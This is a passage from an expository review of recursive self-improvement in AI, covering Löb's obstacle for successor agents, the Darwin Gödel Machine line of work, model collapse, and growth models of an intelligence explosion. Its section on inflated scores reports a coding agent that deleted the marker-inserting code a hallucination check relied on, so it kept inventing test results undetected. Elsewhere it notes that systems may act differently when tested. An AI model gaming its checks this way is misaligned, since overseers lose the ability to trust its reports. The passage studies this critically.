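1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ.
2. Then T + ¬φ, which is T with "φ is false" as an extra axiom, is consistent. If the extra axiom led to a contradiction, T would have proved φ.
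3. T + ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ, because □φ would give φ, and φ is false.
4. By the reasoning in step 2, "T does not prove φ" amounts to "T + ¬φ is consistent".
5. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out. T must prove φ after all.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to successors in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a machine runs a power station and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster machine that follows the same rule. It can't predict which actions the new machine will take. It can only establish that the new machine will take an action b if T proves that b is safe. To approve the handover it therefore needs, for every b,

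□(b is safe) → b is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including blowing up the power station. T can't prove that if its axioms are true, so the first machine can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

The naive solution is to give the designer stronger rules than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A designer that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, and that successor can approve one that uses T₀, but the last one cannot approve another this way.

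This obstacle is serious for a chain of successors that has to continue indefinitely, but closer to a nuisance for a chain of known length. The rules grow weaker only in how many further generations they can justify. A T₀ machine may have as much engineering knowledge as a T₂ machine and be far faster. A chain that gains 10% per generation needs 49 generations for a 100-fold increase, so it could start with T₄₉ and end with T₀.

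Logicians have also found some constructions that let every system in an endless chain approve the next. These are only partial remedies, because approving too freely leads to the procrastination paradox. For example, a machine that must press a button once, at any time it likes, proves that its successor will press it and so leaves it alone. The successor proves the same about its own successor, and no machine ever presses the button. Another partial remedy gives up certainty. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin above zero. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang likewise accept approximate trust over a limited number of steps.

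Löb's theorem prevents a designer from approving in advance all the proofs that a successor might ever find. If the successor shows its proof that an action is safe, the designer can still check that proof line by line and accept the result. The designer can also prove particular facts about a successor, such as that it never sends a signal to a certain valve. The theorem limits only what a designer can prove, so the designer can still decide to build the successor based on other evidence, just as mathematicians take on students without being able to prove that their own reasoning is reliable.

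### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. An agent consists of the model and the ordinary code around it, which supplies instructions, tools and a procedure for using them. Because that code is software, a coding agent can edit it.

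The process starts with an archive that holds one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. The language model reads records of the parent's failures on a set of test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
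4. The new agent attempts the test tasks and receives a score.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score α, the fraction of tasks it solves, and on n, the number of working offspring it already has. The chance is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent that solves only 20% and has none. The search therefore favours agents that solve more tasks and have fewer working offspring.

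After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 exercises used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The agents made improvements that a sensible engineer might make, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of rewriting it all, as the first agent did, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

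Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full method | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most relevant to a chain of designers. In that setup the starting agent made every change, so improvements in later agents never carried over into the design work. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, although its progress soon tapered off. Ordinary search with an unchanging designer therefore accounts for about 60% of the gain, and designers that improved account for the rest. In the full SWE-bench run, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5%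 when the starting agent made every change. This is modest evidence that better agents were better designers.

Without an archive (last row), one bad change spoils the only line of descent, because the search has no earlier agent to return to. In the full run, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a search that accepted only immediate gains would have missed the best agent.

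The language model, the tests, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same throughout, however, so the chain improved only the agent's code around the model. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside the first and the best SWE-bench agents, they scored 19% and 59.5%, so much of the improvement carried over to a different model. In the same test on Polyglot, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The researchers read both results as signs of general improvement, but a gain of about one point on Polyglot is weak evidence for that.

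They intended for such agents to eventually rewrite their own training programs to produce better models, but postponed this because of the resources it would take. One SWE-bench run already took about two weeks.

### The descendants of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Other groups have since varied almost every part of the design. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, an earlier related system in which the best-scoring agent from each round makes the next changes. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continued this line of work in August.

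In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang and colleagues report the most interesting result for a chain of successors, that an agent's score on coding tasks doesn't reliably predict how good its descendants will be. So they judge an agent by its descendants' combined scores, as a breeder judges a bull by its calves. Searching this way produced better agents with less computing. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, someone who knew the true value of this measure could use it to imitate Schmidhuber's machine.

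This matters for Good's argument, which assumes that a more capable designer has a higher design capacity. Editing an agent's code is a coding task, so ability and design capacity should probably be more closely linked in coding agents than almost anywhere else. If higher ability doesn't always bring higher design capacity even there, the assumption needs to be checked in each case.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried to separate the two. The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn an agent's failures into suggestions for change. In their version, agents can also rewrite the procedure for making changes. On coding it did about as well as the original. They also had it design rewards for training a simulated robot and predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. On the second task, its median score on new papers reached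 0.71, against 0 for the original method and 0.59 for a version adapted to the task by hand. The difference from the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. The starting score of 0 reflected answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning the right format.

They then measured design capacity almost directly. They froze a designer and let it produce up to 50 new agents for an unfamiliar task, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They recorded how much better the best new agent was than the starting agent. The median gain for the original designer was zero. Designers that had evolved on the robot and paper-review tasks achieved a substantial gain, and nearly all of it came from their improved way of making changes. The habits these designers had acquired included keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking which changes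 had worked.

This is the best evidence so far that such a process can improve its own ability to improve. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the language models and the scoring fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed how parents were chosen. They write that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the programs that evaluate agents evolve alongside the agents, but holds the standard fixed for a period before each change, so that agents within a period compete on equal terms. It outperformed a version of the Huxley-Gödel method on two coding benchmarks, and also made progress on writing papers and proofs, where no fixed test can score the work directly. In coding, real test results provide a check on the evaluators. For papers, the evaluators need some other check, or they and the agents could converge on the same standards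 without the work getting better.

### Better scores without better systems

Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw a plain case of this in a smaller experiment. Their coding agents sometimes claimed that a test had passed when they had not run it. The experimenters put special markers in the records of real tool use, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the model was inventing the result. Agents received up to 2 points for not inventing results. The experimenters told them not to change the markers and hid the scoring code from them.

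One agent scored 1.67 through honest improvements, such as removing invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, because it had deleted the code that inserted the markers the check relied on. The model still invented results, but the check could no longer detect them. Agents cheated this way more often when they could read the scoring code.

A chain that selects successors by score would have kept the agent that cheated and discarded the honest one. Every descendant would then have inherited the cheat, because it too would have lacked the markers.

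Scores can also rise by luck. Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 50 tasks. Their scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best score will be about 67% on average. The search would appear to have raised the score from 50% to 67%, even though no agent had improved. On fresh tasks, the winner's score would fall back towards 50%. The best Polyglot agent's score dropped from 38% on the search exercises to 30.7% on the full set, which is consistent with this effect, although the full set also confirms that most of the gain was real.

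A larger test set reduces the effect of luck and a better guarded one prevents tampering, but neither helps if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, agents selected for passing automatic tests may write code that passes but that no one can maintain. As successors get better, they find such gaps between test and purpose more easily, and the designer has more trouble noticing them.

### Learning from one's own output

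The language model inside these agents learned from text that people wrote. If a chain also replaces the model, each new model needs training data, and the cheapest source is text generated by the previous model.

The danger shows up in a very simple case. Suppose that a fraction p of writers say "sofa" and the rest say "couch". A model learns p and generates n examples. The next model sees only those examples and takes the fraction of sofas among them, p′, as the truth. On average p′ equals p, so there is no bias towards either word. But p′ varies from sample to sample with variance p(1 − p)/n, and a little algebra gives

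average of p′(1 − p′) = (1 − 1/n) × p(1 − p).

If a share p of writers say "sofa" and the rest say "couch", the chance that two random writers use different words is 2p(1 − p). With n examples per generation, that chance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n on average each generation, so with 100 examples it halves after 69 generations. Eventually everyone uses the same word, and the chain can't recover the other because it no longer appears in any later model's training data. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

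Variety is lost very slowly when words are common and samples are large. With a million examples, halving the variety takes about 700,000 generations. Rare things disappear first. For example, a word that makes up 1% of uses has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and so of vanishing in a single generation.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found much faster decay in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. Real models add their own errors to the sampling errors, and these accumulated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers also trained each generation on a random tenth of the original articles,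 the models declined much less.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointing out that developers usually keep their old data. In their experiments with language, images and molecules, models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but didn't collapse when the output was added to it.

In the sofa example, keeping every batch limits the loss of variety because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. If the original batch counts as the first, the second makes up half of the data when it is added, the third a third, and the kth 1/k. The kth batch therefore multiplies variety by 1 − 1/(nk²) instead of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of examples in each batch. With 100 examples in each batch, the total loss over infinitely many generations is less than 0.65%, because 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to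 about 0.645.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, however, cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a very small share of generated text stopped larger training sets from producing better models. Keeping the old data also only prevents loss, without teaching later models anything new.

A model that trains on its own outputs has to keep the good ones and discard the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on games against itself and became far stronger, because the rules of Go settle who won each game. How well this works depends on how often the check on the outputs is wrong and how often the model is right. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model gets 20% of problems right, then out of 100 answers the check passes 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 71% of the new training data is correct. If a successor moves on to harder problems and gets only 1% right,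 then out of 1,000 answers the same check passes 10 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so only 9% of the new training data is correct.

The same check can be good enough for one generation and nearly useless for the next. A chain of successors that tackles harder and harder problems needs increasingly accurate checks.

### What a closed system could learn

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind gave three conditions under which a system that receives no new information from outside could master any ability an outside observer might want it to have. Its feedback has to be informative and agree with what the observer wants, the experience it generates has to be broad enough to cover the ability, and the system needs enough capacity and computing power.

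AlphaGo Zero met all three conditions for Go. For a system that talks to itself, Schaul sets aside the need for computing power, which may be met without special effort, and concentrates on the other two conditions. The system has to judge its own work by a standard that stays in line with the observer's, because the observer is outside and can't intervene. It also has to avoid drifting into a narrow range of topics. He suggests that it play many language games, such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule.

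"Any ability" is a strong claim, and it depends heavily on the condition about breadth. Schaul's argument allows for facts that a closed system can't work out, such as the contents of an unopened letter, because no experience it could generate would cover them. The games also leave part of the feedback problem unsolved, because a scoring rule can determine who won a negotiation, but something still has to choose which games are worth playing.

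The computer scientist Hector Zenil reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2026. He treats self-training as a process in which each model learns from a mixture of outside data and its predecessor's output. He proves that if the share of outside data falls towards zero, the models' output becomes less varied and their representation of the world drifts randomly from the truth.

The result depends on that share disappearing, because a small but steady supply from outside is enough to stop the decay. In the sofa case, if each of the 100 examples has a 10% chance of coming from a real writer, variety settles at about 95% of its original level.

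Zenil's theorem also concerns models that copy the statistics of their data, which a model trained only on checked answers doesn't do. He argues that learning from imperfect checks fails in a similar way, and the calculation for hard problems partly supports this. But AlphaGo Zero trained without outside data, using a perfect check, and didn't degrade. Zenil thinks improvement could continue if systems searched for short programs that explain the data, so he is objecting to one way of running a chain.

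Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a different barrier, the introspection threshold. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can obtain a complete description of itself, simulate its own behaviour and use the results to decide what to change. They compare this to von Neumann's reproducing machine, which needed a description of itself to copy. They show that such programs can exist using Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can have access to its own source code.

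They also prove that a program needs this structure to be able to rewrite any part of itself in any way it chooses. The proof holds if nothing outside the program supplies its code and the program works out its own changes, though it may use rewards from outside. They then review evidence that present language models know little about their own workings. The models can't read their own weights while running, and their reports about themselves may only repeat how people talk about AI.

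The theorem is sound, but its assumptions and conclusion don't fit a chain of designers very well. The first assumption fails because a laboratory keeps its models' weights in files, which any system working there can be given. A chain also needs only a better successor, which may be an entirely new network, rather than the power to rewrite everything. The engineers who trained AlphaGo Zero built a different network, let it play and counted its wins, without reading the weights of earlier programs to work out what to change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that outside rewards avoid the difficulty of predicting which changes will help, but they object that a system relying on those rewards still depends on an outside judge. This makes the system less independent, but it doesn't limit how capable its successors can become.

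Even a system that could rewrite all its own code would need a way to tell which rewrites help. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the programs that Schmidhuber's machine proposes, and the searcher that proposes them, as changing data inside one larger computation. If an ordinary computer with a certain source of outside information could carry out each step, it could carry out the whole process. Rewriting the searcher may save an enormous amount of time, but it doesn't give the machine access to any new source of outside information.

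### Where a reliable signal exists

Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, ranks the signals that self-improving systems use, from formal proof checkers at the top to a system's opinion of its own work at the bottom. It finds that systems have improved most where the signal is strongest. They train themselves successfully on mathematics and code with checkable answers, and get worse elsewhere. The survey also cites an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse by trying. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision improved fluency much more than faithfulness to the original.

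With the best signals, the judge doesn't have to be as capable as the system it judges. A short program can check a formal proof that no person could have found. A referee who knows only the rules can record the result of a Go match. Anyone with a stopwatch can tell which of two programs finishes first, and anyone who writes down a forecast can later see whether it came true. In weak-to-strong training, a poor judge can sometimes bring out much of a strong model's ability, but the method worked least well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, where there is no fact to check against.

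Software tests are less reliable than proofs because they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Experiments in physics or biology are reliable but slow, and even a faster designer has to wait for bacteria to grow. Human raters and AI judges are even less reliable than tests because they favor work that looks right, and a more capable successor will be better at producing such work whether or not it is right.

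AI designers use signals from every part of this range. A laboratory can measure how fast a chip runs, how much computing a training method needs to reach a given accuracy, and how well a model predicts text it has never seen. An engineer or a machine can recognise an improvement on these measures without understanding why it works. Genewein and colleagues suggest that data from systems acting in simulations and in the real world may also make up for a shortage of human text. Such data includes the results of the systems' actions.

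It is much harder to tell whether a successor has better judgment about which research to pursue. The results of a research direction may take years to appear, and the laboratory never sees what the alternatives would have produced. The survey notes that part of the problem is deciding what deserves to be checked in the first place. It is equally hard to test whether a successor will still behave well in situations its designers haven't imagined, because a capable system may recognise a test and behave differently outside it. A chain of successors can go a long way on measurable improvements, such as speed and accuracy, but a designer who relies on these alone will learn rather little about whether its successors are choosing the right things to do.

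## How large the gains per generation are: growth models and measurements

A designer that can recognise an improvement still has to find one, and improvements get harder to find. Progress along a chain of successors therefore speeds up only if better AI accelerates research more than this rising difficulty slows it. Economists have a standard model of these two effects, and researchers have tried to estimate its most important parameter.

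### The growth equation

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. One way to track S is to measure how much computing it takes to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 did in 2019. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut this amount 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

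Let R be research effort. (In the equation from Bloom and colleagues, S stood for effort.) The model is

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R^λ.

The left side is the speed at which software improves. On the right, β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some of the extra researchers duplicate others' work.

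Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. If we choose units in which R equals S, the equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(1−β+λ),

and dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. So if we define r = λ/β, the threshold is r = 1.

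We can also estimate r from the period when people did the research. If effort grows at a steady rate, software settles into steady growth too. Its growth rate, S^(−β) × R^λ, is then constant, which requires β times the growth rate of S to equal λ times the growth rate of R. Therefore

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort.

In other words, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research.

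When β = 1 and r = 1.3, the growth rate is S^0.3, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, times as long as the one before. With the same β and r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.81 | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 years |

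Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. All further doublings, however many, would fit into another eight months if r = 1.3, but the eleventh alone would take eight years if r = 0.7.

An r of 1.3 with β at 1 is slightly odd, because λ would then be 1.3, and doubling the researchers would more than double the speed of progress. If λ is 1 and β is 0.77, r is still 1.3, but each doubling takes 0.85 times as long as the last. r determines whether growth accelerates, and β affects how sharply it does.

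Jafari and colleagues prove a more general version. If a system's capability I improves at a rate of at least a × I^p, where a is a positive constant and p is greater than 1, its capability reaches infinity in a finite time. This can't happen if p is 1 or less and a stays bounded. In the equation above, p is 1 − β + λ. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions usually turn this growth into an S-shaped curve long before capability could reach infinity. Nobody knows when growth would slow in this way in AI research.

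The model also describes a growing population of AI researchers, none of whom needs to become cleverer. It is therefore closer to the speed explosion than to Good's chain of better minds, although a large enough population might design better minds.

### Estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates r from two growth rates. Its main source for the first is the falling amount of computing that open models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After combining this with three estimates based on training, the paper puts the growth of efficiency at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is

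r = log 2.51 / log 2.36 ≈ 1.07.

Each doubling of research then makes software about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely more than the 2 it needs.

The same paper compares this figure with earlier ones for chess programs (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024), computer vision (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025), and both vision and language models (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025). In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research inputs had grown, and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

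| Source | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

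Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and lies entirely above 1, but it depends on especially uncertain data. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency growth that run from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold, for the whole process of making a model. They assume that research effort triples every year, so the lowest figure gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1. Their own choice, threefold efficiency growth, gives exactly 1.

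The estimate of r depends just as much on its denominator, the growth of research effort. The figure of 1.07 counts only people as research effort, but laboratories also spend heavily on chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that total effort should grow at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by the laboratory's spending on each. If people account for a third of spending and chips for the rest, and chips grow 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total stock of AI chips has, then effort grows almost 3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. That lowers r from 1.07 to about 0.85, which is below the threshold.

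Estimates based on past progress may also be too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that new algorithms had helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training computing and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A is greater than T, better algorithms don't raise capability without more chips. They also offer the more hopeful explanation that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

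### A larger workforce or a more capable one

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability* illustrates the problem with this assumption by using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the model were right, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does.

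The paper therefore divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people must do the rest. The tasks are complements, meaning that a great deal of work on one can't fully make up for neglecting another. Even if AI labour were free and unlimited, total research could not exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is the amount that the human researchers could do alone and σ measures how easily the tasks substitute for one another. The paper sets σ at 0.61. Free AI labour on half of the tasks could then raise research at most 6-fold, and on 90% of them about 370-fold.

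To keep accelerating, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep raising this limit. It also has to become more efficient, because otherwise learning new tasks only spreads the same AI workforce over more work. Each requirement has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. The estimate of 1.07 is for efficiency.

To estimate the capability version of r, the paper uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a system completes half of the time. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and one study attributes 46% of its growth to better software. The paper uses human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks to calculate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. If 10% of the work remained, one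 doubling would leave 4% and the next 1.6%. The resulting estimate of r is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

That estimate is probably too optimistic. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent a laboratory's work, and the calculation assumes longer tasks are always harder for AI. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to decide which experiment to run, and a system that can program for ten hours might still make that decision badly.

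The paper also drew each uncertain input at random from its plausible range, 200,000 times. Both versions of r were above 1 in 49% of the draws. The author warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would therefore resolve more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs together.

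### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If a laboratory gained a million artificial researchers but no more chips, many of those researchers might spend their time waiting for results. The growth model in *Efficiency vs Capability* leaves this problem out, since its chips only run the artificial researchers.

The problem is less serious if thought can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, and firms respond by using 2% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2.

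Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a laboratory whose AI systems can fully replace its researchers while its chips stay fixed:

- If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1.
- If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1. If that share is a half, r must be above 2.
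- If it is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

The last condition is very demanding. If it held, growth would explode even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI, and the record contains no evidence of such growth.

The elasticity estimate comes from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one firm in one year. It is based on how the ratio of research computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

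The first version of the model measures computing in raw operations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing and researchers can easily substitute for each other. The second assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because the price of a single operation fell sharply, while the price of an experiment on the scale of the newest model rose faster than wages.

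Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

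Eth and Davidson considered the same bottleneck, along with the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. They found possible workarounds that could still allow a runaway loop. One reason it could happen is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

This helps if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, since doubling efficiency then doubles the number of experiments they can run. If they need runs as large as the newest model, the number stays the same, because the laboratory will use the same efficiency gains to make that model more capable. Researchers who could reliably predict large-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size could do a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-scale run, which would ease the bottleneck considerably. AI systems doing the research would ease it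 too if they got better at making these predictions, but nobody has measured whether they do.

### Delay, and gains that get lost

In the growth equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately, but a real laboratory must first test the improvement, combine it with others, train a new model and deploy it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds to the equation the delay before a capability gain speeds up research and the share of the potential gain that remains after these steps. An idea adds nothing to the next generation if it fails in testing, conflicts with other changes or goes unreviewed because no reviewer has time.

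He defines a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = surviving share × gain in research productivity / rate at which progress gets harder.

Improvements multiply if the number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, as with k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor. In one of Burtsev's examples the gain is 3 and the difficulty is 2, but only half of the gain survives, so the number is 0.75. As AI gets better, the surviving share rises to 0.88 and the difficulty to 2.5, which brings the number slightly above 1. Later nearly all of the gain survives, but the difficulty has reached 4 and the number falls back to about 0.75. Improvements therefore multiply for a while and then stop multiplying on their own, unless a new approach opens up new ideas.

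The delay limits the speed of amplification. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research the laboratory does during each cycle. So a fixed delay rules out the infinite growth in finite time that the simple equation allows. To go faster, the laboratory has to shorten the cycle or increase the reproduction number.

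Feedback below the threshold can also speed up progress a great deal. Burtsev simulated a world that, without feedback, reaches an arbitrary "artificial general intelligence" level after 24 years and a "superintelligence" level after 96. Weak feedback that never pushed the number above 1 brought superintelligence forward by 22 years. With very strong feedback, the simulated world reached both levels within five years, less than six months apart. These results aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and nobody has measured the main inputs.

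His model also extends to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold. But if both improve by one unit, each gains another 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units, so the pair is above it. A company could therefore measure its own loop and find it too weak to sustain itself, even though the industry's loop was strong enough.

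### What the laboratories have measured

AI systems have already improved the process that makes AI systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of the code that Google uses to train its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

These two numbers imply that the code took up only about 5% of the training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5% shorter. A laboratory would need 69 savings of 1% to halve its training time, so a single one raises r very little. It was still a real gain in a working system, and Google can use the time saved for more research.

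Anthropic reports much larger gains on a test in which its models speed up code for training a small language model. Successive versions of Claude raised the speed-up from about 3-fold to 52-fold. The code in such a test probably still contains easily fixed inefficiencies that engineers have long since removed from a laboratory's real training code, so a 52-fold gain on the test doesn't mean Anthropic can train its next model 52 times as fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

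Laboratories also report how much of their work AI does. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that choosing research directions remained a bottleneck. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

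Anthropic has since tried to measure research more broadly. It sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and has published only totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI, which is more informative than the 26% figure because it concerns what the research achieved.

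People's estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. In an April 2026 survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at about 4-fold, while technical workers surveyed by METR put theirs between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. Such estimates can be far off. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them faster.

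There is less evidence about whether AI systems can do the harder parts of research. Anthropic compared AI systems' decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its own researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. However, making a good decision within a project that people have already chosen is easier than choosing the project. Among outside studies, Si and colleagues found that experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but Trehan and Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects by themselves and found weaknesses in judgment and execution.

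### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues used some of these figures to estimate how strong the whole loop is. In their model, progress accelerates without extra people or chips if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

The first factor is r, which they take to be 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results. Doubling the efficiency of training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which means about 15% more effort for every point.

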